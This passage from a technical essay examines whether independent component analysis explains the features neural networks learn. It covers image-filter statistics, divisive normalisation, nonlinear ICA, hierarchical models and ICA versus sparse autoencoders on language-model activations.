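| Convolutional layers initialised this way | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Training accuracy after 1,000 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
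|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 68% | 56% |

The inputs alone thus give several layers a useful initialization, which mainly speeds up training. But this supports an unsupervised model based on covariance, which is closer to PCA than to ICA. The proof covers only Gaussian inputs, which have no structure beyond the covariance for ICA to recover. In a small network, sampling first-layer filters from a Gaussian distribution with the learned covariance recovered almost all the benefit of training on random labels, so little of that benefit depended on higher-order structure in the filters. To test ICA specifically, one could train AlexNet on random labels and check whether Gabor filters appear and whether the kurtosis of their projections rises as it does with real labels.

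Self-supervised networks learn without labels, from tasks built out of the images themselves, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports that, with three such methods, many altered versions of a single image trained the first few layers about as well as millions of labelled images did. This suggests that early layers need little information about object classes. However, the comparison measures how useful the layers are, and equally useful layers could contain different filters.

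### When an unsupervised model is a fair substitute

How much labels change a first-layer filter probably depends mostly on the size of the patch it covers. An 11 × 11 patch contains little information about which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belongs to, so training with labels is unlikely to favour one edge over another. An unsupervised model is therefore a reasonable substitute for the first layer of a convolutional network trained on varied photographs, at least for predicting the general shape of its filters. It is a poor substitute for the first layer of a fully connected network trained on a narrow task, like the lipstick detector, because each filter covers the whole face and can respond to whatever predicts the label.

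Later convolutional layers combine information from larger areas, so labels should affect them more. This fits Guth and Ménard's finding that networks trained on true and random labels had channel weights with little similarity. Even in the first layer, labels can speed up learning without changing which filters the network eventually finds.

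## What a single linear layer cannot represent

Premise 4 extends the comparison with ICA to the later layers of an image classifier, which respond to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The simplest extension, running ICA again on its own outputs once per layer, adds nothing if every layer is linear.

### Why stacking linear ICA gains nothing

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the first layer applies the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) to three pixels and the second adds the results, this is the same as applying the single filter (1, 0, −1). In general, a layer W₁ followed by a layer W₂ multiplies the input by the matrix W₂W₁, so a single linear layer could compute any feature of the second layer directly from the input.

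A second pass of ICA doesn't even find different filters. The outputs of the first pass are already white, so the second pass can only rotate them. But the first pass has already chosen the rotation with the least Gaussian outputs, and rotating twice is the same as rotating once by a different amount. The best second rotation is therefore no rotation, apart from changes of order and sign. This is true even if photographs are not sums of independent sources. (If the first pass stopped at a local optimum, or the second uses another contrast function, the filters may change, but one layer could still hold them.)

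Any gain from depth therefore requires a nonlinearity between the layers, though a nonlinearity may not be enough. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are s₁² and s₂², or any other function of s₁ alone and function of s₂ alone, and a second ICA would again return its inputs. The second ICA can find something new only if the outputs of the first are still dependent, so an account of depth based on ICA requires that the ICA model's assumption of independent sources be false for photographs.

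### Magnitudes that rise and fall together

The independence that ICA assumes does not hold for photographs. Lyu and Simoncelli (2009), in *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, report that the size of one filter's response predicts the variance of a neighbouring filter's response, even for filters found by ICA. For example, a patch with strong contrast tends to produce large responses in many filters, while a patch of clear sky produces small responses in all of them.

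Suppose two filters respond to a patch with s₁ = σe₁ and s₂ = σe₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables and σ is the patch's contrast. Let σ² be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The responses are uncorrelated and each has variance one. But a response of s₁ = 3 almost certainly comes from a high-contrast patch, so it raises the expected value of s₂² from 1 to about 1.8, while s₂ is still equally likely to be positive or negative.

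No rotation can remove this dependence. The distribution is rotationally symmetric, with an excess kurtosis of 1.92 in every direction, so all pairs of perpendicular axes score equally under ICA.

Lyu and Simoncelli found that, after ICA, the joint distribution of responses at two neighbouring points in filtered photographs had nearly circular contours and about the same kurtosis in every direction. Responses 32 pixels apart were much closer to independent.

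They also tested blocks of up to 15 × 15 pixels by measuring the kurtosis of random projections. A random projection adds up many ICA outputs, so it would look almost Gaussian if the outputs were independent. To simulate independence, they resampled each output separately, which preserves its distribution but destroys any dependence between outputs. As the blocks grew, the kurtosis of the resampled projections moved towards the Gaussian value, but the projections of the real data stayed heavy-tailed. Their kurtosis varied between directions slightly more than it would for a spherically symmetric distribution, and ICA can use this small variation to choose its directions.

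*Natural Image Coding in V1* reports the same result for patches of 7 × 7 pixels. With average brightness removed, the outputs of random whitening filters roughly followed a Laplace distribution. For colour images, the fitted distributions have an excess kurtosis of about 2.7 for the random filters and 6.2 for the ICA filters.

Lyu and Simoncelli also report that a 1996 study by Roland Baddeley found that even filters with random weights that sum to zero have highly kurtotic outputs on photographs. This makes it more plausible that the ImageNet networks raised the kurtosis of their first-layer projections partly by ceasing to respond to overall brightness.

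### Occlusion

Shared contrast is one way in which photographs depart from a sum of independent sources. Occlusion is another. In a sum, two objects at the same place would add their brightness, so values of 0.8 and 0.3 would give 1.1. In a photograph, the nearer object hides the other, and the pixel is 0.8. The brightness of a pixel is

x = ma + (1 − m)b,

where a and b are the brightnesses of the two objects and m is 1 where the nearer one covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere. The unknown shape m multiplies the unknown brightnesses, so no fixed matrix can separate them.

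*Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) studies occlusion with the dead leaves model, which builds an image from an infinitely deep stack of randomly placed flat shapes that cover one another. The model produces sharp edges without any additive sources. An ICA filter that detects an edge in such an image is responding to the border between two objects, not to an independent "edge source".

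### How much redundancy ICA removes

On natural images, ICA removes only slightly more dependence than decorrelation alone. *Factorial coding of natural images* (Bethge, 2006) measured the mutual information between the outputs of several transformations for patches of 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels. All transformations that decorrelated the outputs came within 5% of one another, although their filters looked very different. The extra gain from ICA was always below 2%.

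*Natural Image Coding in V1* repeated the comparison with an ICA algorithm tuned to the measure of redundancy. Its baseline was a random whitening, which makes the outputs uncorrelated but otherwise chooses the axes at random. The table shows how much mutual information each step removes, in bits per dimension of the patch.

| Step | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| From raw pixels to random whitening | 4.07 | 3.13 |
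| Extra reduction with PCA instead | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| Extra reduction with ICA instead | 0.135 | 0.077 |

The last row is 3.2% of the total reduction for colour and 2.4% for greyscale. ICA gains only 1.7% and 1.3% over PCA. Larger patches gave similar results.

Earlier studies had reported much larger advantages, of about 20% for greyscale images and over 100% for colour. *Natural Image Coding in V1* used the same colour images as the study with the largest figure but could not reproduce that figure or explain the difference. Another study found an advantage of 15–20%, but it had filtered its images beforehand, which removes much of the correlation between pixels and so makes any further gain look larger.

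A spherically symmetric model, which has no preferred filters, described the patches better than ICA did. It has only two parameters, which describe the distribution of the whitened data's lengths, while the ICA model for colour patches has more than 10,000. On held-out data, ICA improved on random whitening by 0.164 bits per dimension for colour patches and 0.088 for greyscale, while the spherically symmetric model improved on it by 0.276 and 0.287.

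These percentages weaken premise 2 less than they seem to. Neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that almost any further reduction in redundancy is small compared with what whitening removes. In absolute terms, 0.164 bits in each of 147 dimensions is about 24 bits per colour patch, so the preferred directions are real and easy to detect with enough patches. Also, a network trained to classify images needs directions useful for that task, whether or not they remove redundancy, and the number of bits in a direction does not measure its usefulness.

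The measurements are stronger evidence against the older idea that edge filters exist because they give an efficient code. PCA needed up to one bit per dimension less than ICA to reach the same reconstruction error. Its filters are perpendicular in pixel space, so rounding their outputs distorts the image less. People did not find the ICA components especially independent either. In *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent*, Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann asked participants to predict missing coefficients of image patches from the others. Participants predicted ICA coefficients better than those of the discrete cosine transform, which describes a patch as a sum of waves.

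### Using the shared magnitudes, or removing them

Some models include the remaining dependence. Topographic ICA arranges the sources on a grid and lets the magnitudes of neighbours depend on one another, while independent subspace analysis divides the sources into independent groups but allows dependence within each group. Ribot and colleagues cover a wider family, sᵢ = σᵢeᵢ, where the eᵢ are independent and the magnitudes σᵢ can depend on one another in any way. Such sources are pairwise mean independent, so in general the data still determine the mixing matrix, but the round distribution above is an exception.

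A second layer can also learn from the shared magnitudes. The responses s₁ and s₂ in the example are uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.16. Squaring therefore turns a fourth-order dependence into a pairwise correlation that even PCA can detect.

Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling …*, learned features beyond edges by running FastICA on the outputs of a fixed first layer. At each of 36 positions, this layer applied pairs of Gabor filters with four orientations and three frequencies. The two filters in a pair differed only in phase, and the layer added their squared outputs, which gives the strength of an edge regardless of exactly where its light and dark sides fall. This produced 432 outputs for each of 50,000 patches of natural scenes.

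The second layer learned to combine edges that lie along a line, and many of its features combined several frequencies at the same position and orientation. By one measure, 59% of the features combined frequencies more strongly than 99% of those learned from white noise. In 86% of them, the strongest inputs at all three frequencies had the same position and orientation, compared with 34% for noise. An image reconstructed from one of these features showed a sharp edge without the extra stripes that a single Gabor filter has on either side.

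This is the best evidence here that ICA is informative about a second layer. It shows that the outputs of edge filters contain further structure, which ordinary ICA can find after the outputs are squared. Hyvärinen and colleagues compared their results with the brain and not with a classifier, so their work doesn't show that trained networks learn the same features.

The opposite approach is to remove the shared magnitudes. For round data, Lyu and Simoncelli do this exactly with a method they call radial Gaussianization:

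1. Whiten the data.
2. Measure the length r of each data point.
3. Replace r with a new length g(r), where g is the increasing function that gives the lengths the same distribution as those of Gaussian vectors.
4. Keep the direction of the point unchanged.

Radial Gaussianization rescales the length of the vector of filter responses so that the responses follow a spherical Gaussian distribution, which makes them independent. With 100 filters that share a contrast σ, the length of this vector is close to 10σ, so adjusting it cancels most of the variation in contrast. For pairs of responses less than 16 pixels apart, the method removed nearly all the mutual information. PCA removed about 20% at short distances, and ICA removed no more than PCA. For pairs further apart, which are already close to independent, radial Gaussianization can create dependence.

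A similar operation, divisive normalisation, is common in models of the visual system:

yᵢ = sᵢ/√(b + s₁² + … + sₙ²),

where b is a constant that prevents division by zero. Lyu and Simoncelli show that it closely approximates their method. AlexNet also contains a step of this kind, which divides a filter's output by a measure of the activity of nearby channels. In preliminary results that *Natural Image Coding in V1* describes, normalisation and oriented filters together reduced redundancy by about 10%, and normalisation alone did only 2% worse.

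Squaring passes the shared magnitudes on for the next layer to learn, while normalisation removes them. If the whitened data were exactly spherically symmetric, perfect normalisation would leave only Gaussian noise, and a second ICA would find nothing.

### Nonlinear ICA

Nonlinear ICA drops the assumption that the sources mix linearly. It models the data as x = f(s), where f is an unknown invertible function, and estimates the inverse of f, usually with a deep network. This seems a more natural model of a deep network, but independence alone is no longer enough to find the sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that infinitely many solutions always exist.

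A construction for two variables shows the problem. Let y₁ be the fraction of the data with a smaller x₁ than the current point. Then, among points with the same x₁, let y₂ be the fraction with a smaller x₂. Whatever the data, y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and y₂ is uniform for every value of x₁, so the two are independent. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in the construction also gives an independent pair.

Suppose the sources s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the data are x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. Starting with x₁ gives y₁ = s₁ and y₂ = s₂, the true sources. Starting with x₂ also gives two independent uniform variables, so the distribution of x does not determine which pair is the true sources. In this second pair, however, the first variable depends on both sources. For s = (0.1, 0.4), the first order gives (0.1, 0.4) and the second gives (0.125, 0.2).

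Linear ICA avoids this problem because its filters cannot calculate such fractions. Nonlinear ICA needs other information, such as the time at which each data point was recorded. In 2016 Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proposed cutting a recording into segments and training a network to tell which segment a data point comes from. If source i is Gaussian with variance vᵢ(u) in segment u, the log-probability of the sources is

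log p(s | u) = c(u) − s₁²/(2v₁(u)) − … − sₙ²/(2vₙ(u)),

where c(u) does not depend on s. A perfect classifier has to calculate the differences between these values for different segments. The unknown function f changes the probability of x by the same factor in every segment, so it cancels, and each difference is a weighted sum of s₁², …, sₙ² plus a constant.

The classifier's output layer is linear, so its last hidden layer must contain the squared sources, up to a linear transformation. This requires at least n + 1 segments, and the source variances must differ across them in sufficiently varied ways. If the variances of different sources also change independently, linear ICA can undo the remaining mixture. False solutions like the one above fail because a scrambled pair of sources that is independent in one segment is generally dependent in another.

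If class labels replace the segments, the network is an ordinary classifier, and the condition becomes that the distributions of the sources differ enough between classes. In 2024 Patrik Reizinger and colleagues proved such a result for standard classification with the cross-entropy loss. In their model, each image comes from a hidden vector on a sphere, and the vectors of each class cluster around a centre. With enough varied classes, a perfectly trained classifier recovers the hidden vectors up to a linear transformation. They also found that linear functions could extract various properties of images from networks trained on ImageNet. In 2021 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had proved a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and dissimilar outputs for different images.

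These results support a different version of premise 4. Linear ICA may apply to the last hidden layer, where the remaining ambiguity is a linear mixture, but it does not describe what each layer does. The theorems are also far from the original comparison, because they concern a network's final layers rather than its edge filters. They describe a network that has reached the best possible loss on unlimited data, so they give no sample counts. They also assume that the image determines every hidden variable. Occlusion violates this assumption, because a photograph contains little information about an object behind another.

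### PCA at every layer

If the nonlinearity between layers turns higher-order structure into covariance, PCA may be enough to learn from it. Passi and colleagues tested this idea with an 11-layer network. Each layer applies nine fixed filters to every channel: eight wavelets at different orientations and one blurring filter. The nonlinearity is the magnitude of each wavelet's response, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the outputs of two versions of the wavelet with different phases. This is the square root of the edge strength that Hyvärinen and colleagues used. PCA then compresses the channels, and a final step rescales the result at each position to length one, which is a form of divisive normalisation.

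Passi and colleagues give several reasons for choosing PCA over ICA. The wavelets already detect edges, so the learned part only has to combine them. PCA also has a single best solution, whereas ICA's result can depend on the starting point and the algorithm. They also cite a theory that later stages of vision should devote most resources to the features that vary most, because these are the easiest to estimate from few examples.

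In the test of the last layer, participants chose which of two groups of images matched a third, so guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PCA in the last layer only | 60% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 images | 87% |
| Supervised, one million images | 96% |

The first row shows that PCA on the output of random layers did not produce recognisable features, so the benefit depends on applying PCA throughout the network. Participants responded faster to channels with higher variance (a rank correlation of 0.37). When Passi and colleagues then trained the network on labelled images, it learned faster than one that started from random weights, and keeping its first five layers fixed reduced accuracy only slightly. Shuffling the entries of the principal components removed the advantage. Labels were still necessary for good classification.

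These results suggest that variance is a useful guide in the later layers, but they do not show that it is better than kurtosis. Passi and colleagues did not train a version with ICA, and they supplied the edge filters, the features for which higher-order statistics should matter most. Those statistics still affect what PCA learns from the magnitudes. If Gaussian images with the same covariance replaced the photographs, the second layer would lose most of what distinguishes a contour from a random arrangement of edges.

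The comparison would be clearer with two more versions of the network, one that keeps each layer's principal subspace but rotates the axes at random, and one that chooses the axes with ICA. If the random rotation did as well as PCA, the subspace would explain the result. If ICA did better than both, kurtosis would be useful after all.

### A solvable model with depth

The random hierarchy model focuses on depth and leaves out pixel statistics. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of random rules for generating inputs from a label. Each of n_c classes can produce any of m different strings of s symbols. Each of these symbols can produce any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. Similarly, a face consists of eyes and a mouth, each of which consists of edges. The input is the string at the bottom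 level, of length d = sᴸ, and the task is to name the class.

Strings that come from the same symbol are synonyms, and each string comes from only one symbol. A network that recognises the synonyms at the lowest level can replace each group of s symbols with one, which makes the input s times shorter. Repeating this L times gives the class.

With s = 2, L = 3, eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, there are 8⁸ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about n_c mᴸ examples, which is 4,096 here. In experiments with shorter inputs, two-layer networks needed examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs. That number grows exponentially with the input length d, while n_c mᴸ grows only as a power of d.

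The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Let v be the number of symbols per level, so there are mv possible strings at the lowest level.

1. A class leads to a given position through mᴸ combinations of rules, so each string there has about mᴸ/(mv) ways to appear.
2. Because the rules are random, this number varies between classes by a fraction of about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)). This is the signal, and it is the same for all synonyms.
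3. Among P training examples, about P/(n_c mv) have a given class and a given string at that position, so the relative error of the count is about 1/√(P/(n_c mv)).
4. The signal matches the noise when P = n_c mᴸ.

The networks seem to learn this way. Their second layer stopped distinguishing between synonyms when they were trained on about the predicted number of examples. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that no string was more common in one class than in another, even deep networks did little better than guessing after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

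*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from roughly mᴸ examples if it matches the structure of the data and is trained one layer at a time. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture.

This model differs from ICA in the source of its learning signal. In the example with eight symbols, every possible input occurs equally often, so the symbols at different positions are independent. The inputs therefore have no structure for an unsupervised method to find, and the deep network learns its features entirely from the labels. With fewer rules per symbol, some strings never occur, so the inputs alone contain information about the hierarchy. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) presents an algorithm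 for that case, which groups strings into estimated symbols, level by level, to estimate the hierarchy below the label.

The random hierarchy model is a better model of the later layers than ICA, because it includes labels and a nonlinear hierarchy, and because its estimate of how many examples a network needs agrees with experiments on deep networks trained with labels. It does not replace ICA as an account of the first layer, because its lowest-level symbols already stand for features such as edges, which ICA is meant to explain. Its tree is also rigid, so the parts of an object never shift, overlap or hide one another.

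## ICA applied to the activations of language models

The comparison with AlexNet is between the filters that ICA finds in a network's inputs and the filters that the network learns. With language models, researchers usually run ICA on the activations, the numbers that a trained model's layers compute for a piece of text, and look for directions that people can interpret. This describes what a model has learned without explaining how it learned it, just as PCA can summarise a survey of voters without modelling how they make up their minds. A good description of activations is therefore only indirect evidence for premise 4. It does make the premise more plausible, because if ICA finds useful directions, a later layer that favoured non-Gaussian directions in its input would find useful ones too.

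### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for each word from the contexts in which it appears. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran FastICA on such embeddings and found axes they could name from the highest-scoring words. "Ferrari", for example, scores high on an axis for cars and on another for Italian words.

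A word-intrusion test adds an unrelated word to the top five words of an axis and scores how clearly that word stands out. ICA scored 1.57, PCA 1.13 and ZCA 1.04. All three whiten the data, so the difference must come from higher-order statistics.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on seven languages and paired the axes by correlating the scores of translated words. Axes for first names, ships, plants and meals appeared in every language, but much of the vocabulary did not match across languages. When they used the axes to translate words from English, the top choice was right 19% of the time, compared with under 1% for PCA and 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations.

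Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, moved from embeddings to the activations of the language model Llama 3. They put 250,000 words into a fixed prompt, one at a time, reduced the activations to 512 or 1,024 dimensions with PCA and ran FastICA. They then used GPT-4o to name the components. In one set of 512 components, more than 20 stood for particular languages and more than 40 for computer code. The paper did not compare ICA with other methods, and single words in a fixed prompt reveal little about how the model handles running text.

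### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Standard ICA returns at most one component per dimension, and a language model may represent more features than that. The hypothesis of superposition is that networks do this by giving features directions that are not perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network to study the idea. It compresses n feature values x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

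h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Suppose there are three features, two dimensions and no bias b, and the columns of W are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then Wᵀh is (1, −½, −½). The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are both active with value 1, Wᵀh is (½, ½, −1), so each is recovered at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

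In high dimensions the overlaps can be small. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a bound under which 7,680 unit vectors in 768 dimensions can have a typical overlap as low as 0.034. It is unclear whether real models pack their features this efficiently. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that superposition probably occurs in real networks, but treats it as much less certain that the geometry of its small networks carries over.

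Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *From superposition to sparse codes* that features at least combine additively. In one image model, the activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball were close to the sum of the activations for each alone. They connect this with theorems from nonlinear ICA in which a trained classifier recovers hidden variables up to a linear mixture. If that holds, linear methods could undo the mixture, whether or not the network learned in a way that resembles ICA.

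The most common tool for separating such features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, an activation x passes through

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc,

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …). Each row of M is a feature direction, and there can be many more rows than dimensions. The second term pushes most of the coefficients c to zero. This is close to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, except that one network layer computes the coefficients. It is also a relative of ICA. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, point out that maximum-likelihood ICA with Laplace sources is equivalent to sparse coding with a penalty on absolute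 values.

Cunningham and colleagues scored features by having one language model describe what activates a feature and another predict its activations from the description. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, SAE features scored well above the alternatives, which included ICA, PCA and random directions. ICA was the best of these, matching the SAE in layer 4 and falling just short of it in the final layer. Features with higher kurtosis tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (the paper gives 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another).

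The SAE also loses information. Replacing the activations of layer 2 with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25 to 40. A full set of ICA components only changes the axes, so it loses no information.

### Running ICA on every layer

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that ICA has looked weak on language models partly because standard implementations often fail to converge. They collected one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They ran FastICA with the log cosh contrast and made three changes:

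- They scaled every activation to length one before whitening, so that a few very large ones would not dominate.
- If some components never settled, they accepted the fit once 95% had, and marked the rest as unstable.
- If the fit still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

With the full number of components, the first two changes raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12. Most of the increase came from scaling the activations to length one, which alone allowed 8 layers to pass the original, stricter test.

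Liu and Han then measured excess kurtosis and found that activations along random directions were close to Gaussian, those along SAE directions were clearly less so, and those along ICA directions were the least Gaussian in all three models. The SAE result is more informative than the ICA result, because ICA optimises non-Gaussianity by design, whereas SAE training does not directly optimise kurtosis.

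Language model activations are nearly Gaussian along random directions. Scaling each activation to length one removes most variation in overall magnitude, like that caused by contrast in photographs, so the kurtosis that ICA finds belongs to particular directions.

One million activations is not many by the standards of the theory. It is about 1.7d² for GPT-2 Small, where the dimension d is 768, but only about 0.2d² for Gemma, where d is 2,304. With far fewer than d² activations, a component may point at a single example and would not respond predictably to new text, so it is important to test components on new prompts.

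### Labelling the components

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, and expert annotators tried to label them. For each component, the annotators read the text that activated it most strongly, guessed what it responded to and wrote new prompts to test the guess. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence.

One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. A second expert wrote further prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported.

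The annotators failed mainly on components that were nearly Gaussian. In Liu and Han's full list, ten components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators could not label six of these and had low confidence in three more, but they failed on only two of the other 140. One would expect this if the activations had fewer strong non-Gaussian directions than dimensions. As *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes, ICA returns as many components as the user requests, even if some contain only noise.

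However, the success rate of 142 out of 150 has no baseline, because Liu and Han do not report how many random, PCA or SAE directions the same annotators could label with the same effort. The annotators also knew which method had produced the components, and the second expert saw the original label before testing it. A blind test with all four kinds of direction would show whether ICA's components are unusually easy to interpret or whether an expert can label almost any direction with enough effort.

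### Benchmarks against SAEs and PCA

SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, relies less on human judgement. Its sparse-probing test picks the few features that differ most between two groups of texts, such as world news and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. On average over eight datasets, ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. ICA and PCA only choose new axes for the activations, so ICA's axes seem to line up better with the categories in these datasets.

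In another test, Liu and Han removed the features most closely tied to one category and checked whether this harmed a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others. ICA beat the public SAEs when the number of removed features was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it when the number was large.

GPT-2 Small has at most 768 ICA components per layer but tens of thousands of SAE features, so removing ten components is usually a larger edit than removing ten SAE features. Liu and Han use this difference in feature count to explain why SAEs improve as more features are removed, but it may also partly explain ICA's early lead. They caution that the test is sensitive to its settings.

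ICA and SAEs find related but not identical directions. The median ICA component in each model's audit sample had a cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.44 with its closest SAE direction. In GPT-2 Small, the closest of 30,000 SAE directions would have a similarity of only about 0.15 by chance. ICA components and SAE features also differ in how their activations change over a sentence. One ICA component related to finance in GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE features mostly peaked on single tokens (words or pieces of words).

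### ICA with more features than dimensions

Podosinnikova and colleagues explain that whitening cannot make the source directions perpendicular when there are more sources than dimensions. Methods for this case, called overcomplete ICA, do not require perpendicular directions.

Even when there are more sources than dimensions, ICA can in principle recover the mixing matrix. If no source is Gaussian, this requires only that no two columns of the matrix are parallel. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, prove that with one Gaussian source, almost every matrix is identifiable as long as there are at most m(m − 1)/2 sources in m dimensions. For the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the limit is 294,528 sources.

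However, knowing the matrix is not enough to recover the sources. Suppose that x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃. The observation (1, 1) could come from the sources (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and more data cannot determine which. Choosing between them requires another assumption. For example, assuming that few sources are active at once favours (0, 0, 1). SAEs are trained using this assumption.

The computation is also large, because the fourth cumulants of 768-dimensional activations fill a matrix of 768² by 768² entries, or about 348 billion. Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid this matrix. They weight each example x by exp(t·x), where t is a random vector, and compute the covariance of the weighted data. Each covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is a column of the mixing matrix. With enough different vectors t, an optimisation can extract the columns one at a time.

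They prove that this works for up to about 2m log m sources in random directions, or roughly 10,000 for m = 768, and conjecture that it works for m²/4, or about 147,000. But the method needs more covariance matrices than there are sources, and for 10,000 sources in 768 dimensions these matrices would contain about 6 billion numbers. The experiments used synthetic data and small photographs, and Liu and Han leave overcomplete ICA of language models to future work. The theory also assumes that the sources are independent, but many features of text occur together.

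SAEs do not establish how many overlapping features a model has. Miller and colleagues found that penalising overlap between SAE directions during training reduced it, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the SAE rather than the model, although the researchers also fine-tuned the model to work with the penalised SAE.

### Kurtosis and rare tokens

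High kurtosis may favour components that detect a single token over those that track broader meaning. Liu and Han measured how much context a component needs by cutting the preceding text to between one and 11 tokens and recording the shortest piece that kept the component among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component for the word "after", with an excess kurtosis of 298, needed only that token, while one for repeated section headers, with an excess kurtosis of 23, needed 7.7 tokens on average.

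Liu and Han suggest that this explains why features with high kurtosis are easier to interpret, since a narrow pattern is visible in the examples. Rarity probably contributes to the correlation as well. If a feature is on for a fraction p of tokens and off for the rest, its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The table also gives the average of log cosh, the contrast that Liu and Han used, for the feature scaled to mean zero and variance one. For a Gaussian, this average is 0.375.

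| Share of tokens with the feature on | Excess kurtosis | Average of log cosh |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.361 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 0.280 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.098 |
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.031 |

By both measures, rare features look less Gaussian than common ones. Kurtosis barely detects a topic that covers a fifth of the text, however much that topic matters to the model's predictions. If a model has more features than dimensions, ICA will therefore tend to use its limited number of components for rare features.

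About 65 of the 142 labelled components responded mainly to a word's identity or spelling, and the others to phrases, sentence structure, topics or more distant context. Components that depended on more context became more common in later layers, although those that depended on the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

### Untrained networks as a control

A component can be interpretable even if the network didn't learn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They asked a language model to describe each feature and then to recognise the tokens that activated it. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one. The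 difference was clearer in small models.

Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests that much of the interpretable structure came from the text. However, features in the randomised models responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

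Heap and colleagues consider, as one explanation, that random weights preserve sparse structure in the input. If x = Dz, where few entries of z are active, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is still a mixture of the same sparse features. The argument is stronger for ICA because, if W is invertible, whitening cancels the effect of W except for a rotation, so ICA finds the same components before and after the multiplication.

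A rough calculation suggests that untrained models would contain directions with very high kurtosis. Suppose each token has a random embedding of length one in 768 dimensions, and a particular word makes up one token in 1,000. The projection onto that word's embedding is 1 when the word occurs. Otherwise it is close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The projection's excess kurtosis is about 190, not far from the 298 for the "after" component from the first layer of GPT-2.

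Liu and Han did not run ICA on an untrained model, and apparently no published study has. Their random directions are a different control, because they come from a trained network. The token detectors are therefore weak evidence about learning. Components that need a lot of context, such as one in Gemma that responds to references to one of two recent alternatives, are better evidence. Even these should be compared with components from an untrained model.

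This objection does not apply when ICA is run on word embeddings with each word counted once. Without training, those embeddings would follow a Gaussian distribution, with no groups of related words, so an axis for cars or plants must come from training.

The Pythia models would suit the missing control, because their developers released checkpoints from before and during training. Running ICA on each checkpoint would show when components that depend on context appear. One could test premise 4 more directly by running ICA on a layer's input and checking whether the layer's input weights turn towards the ICA directions during training.
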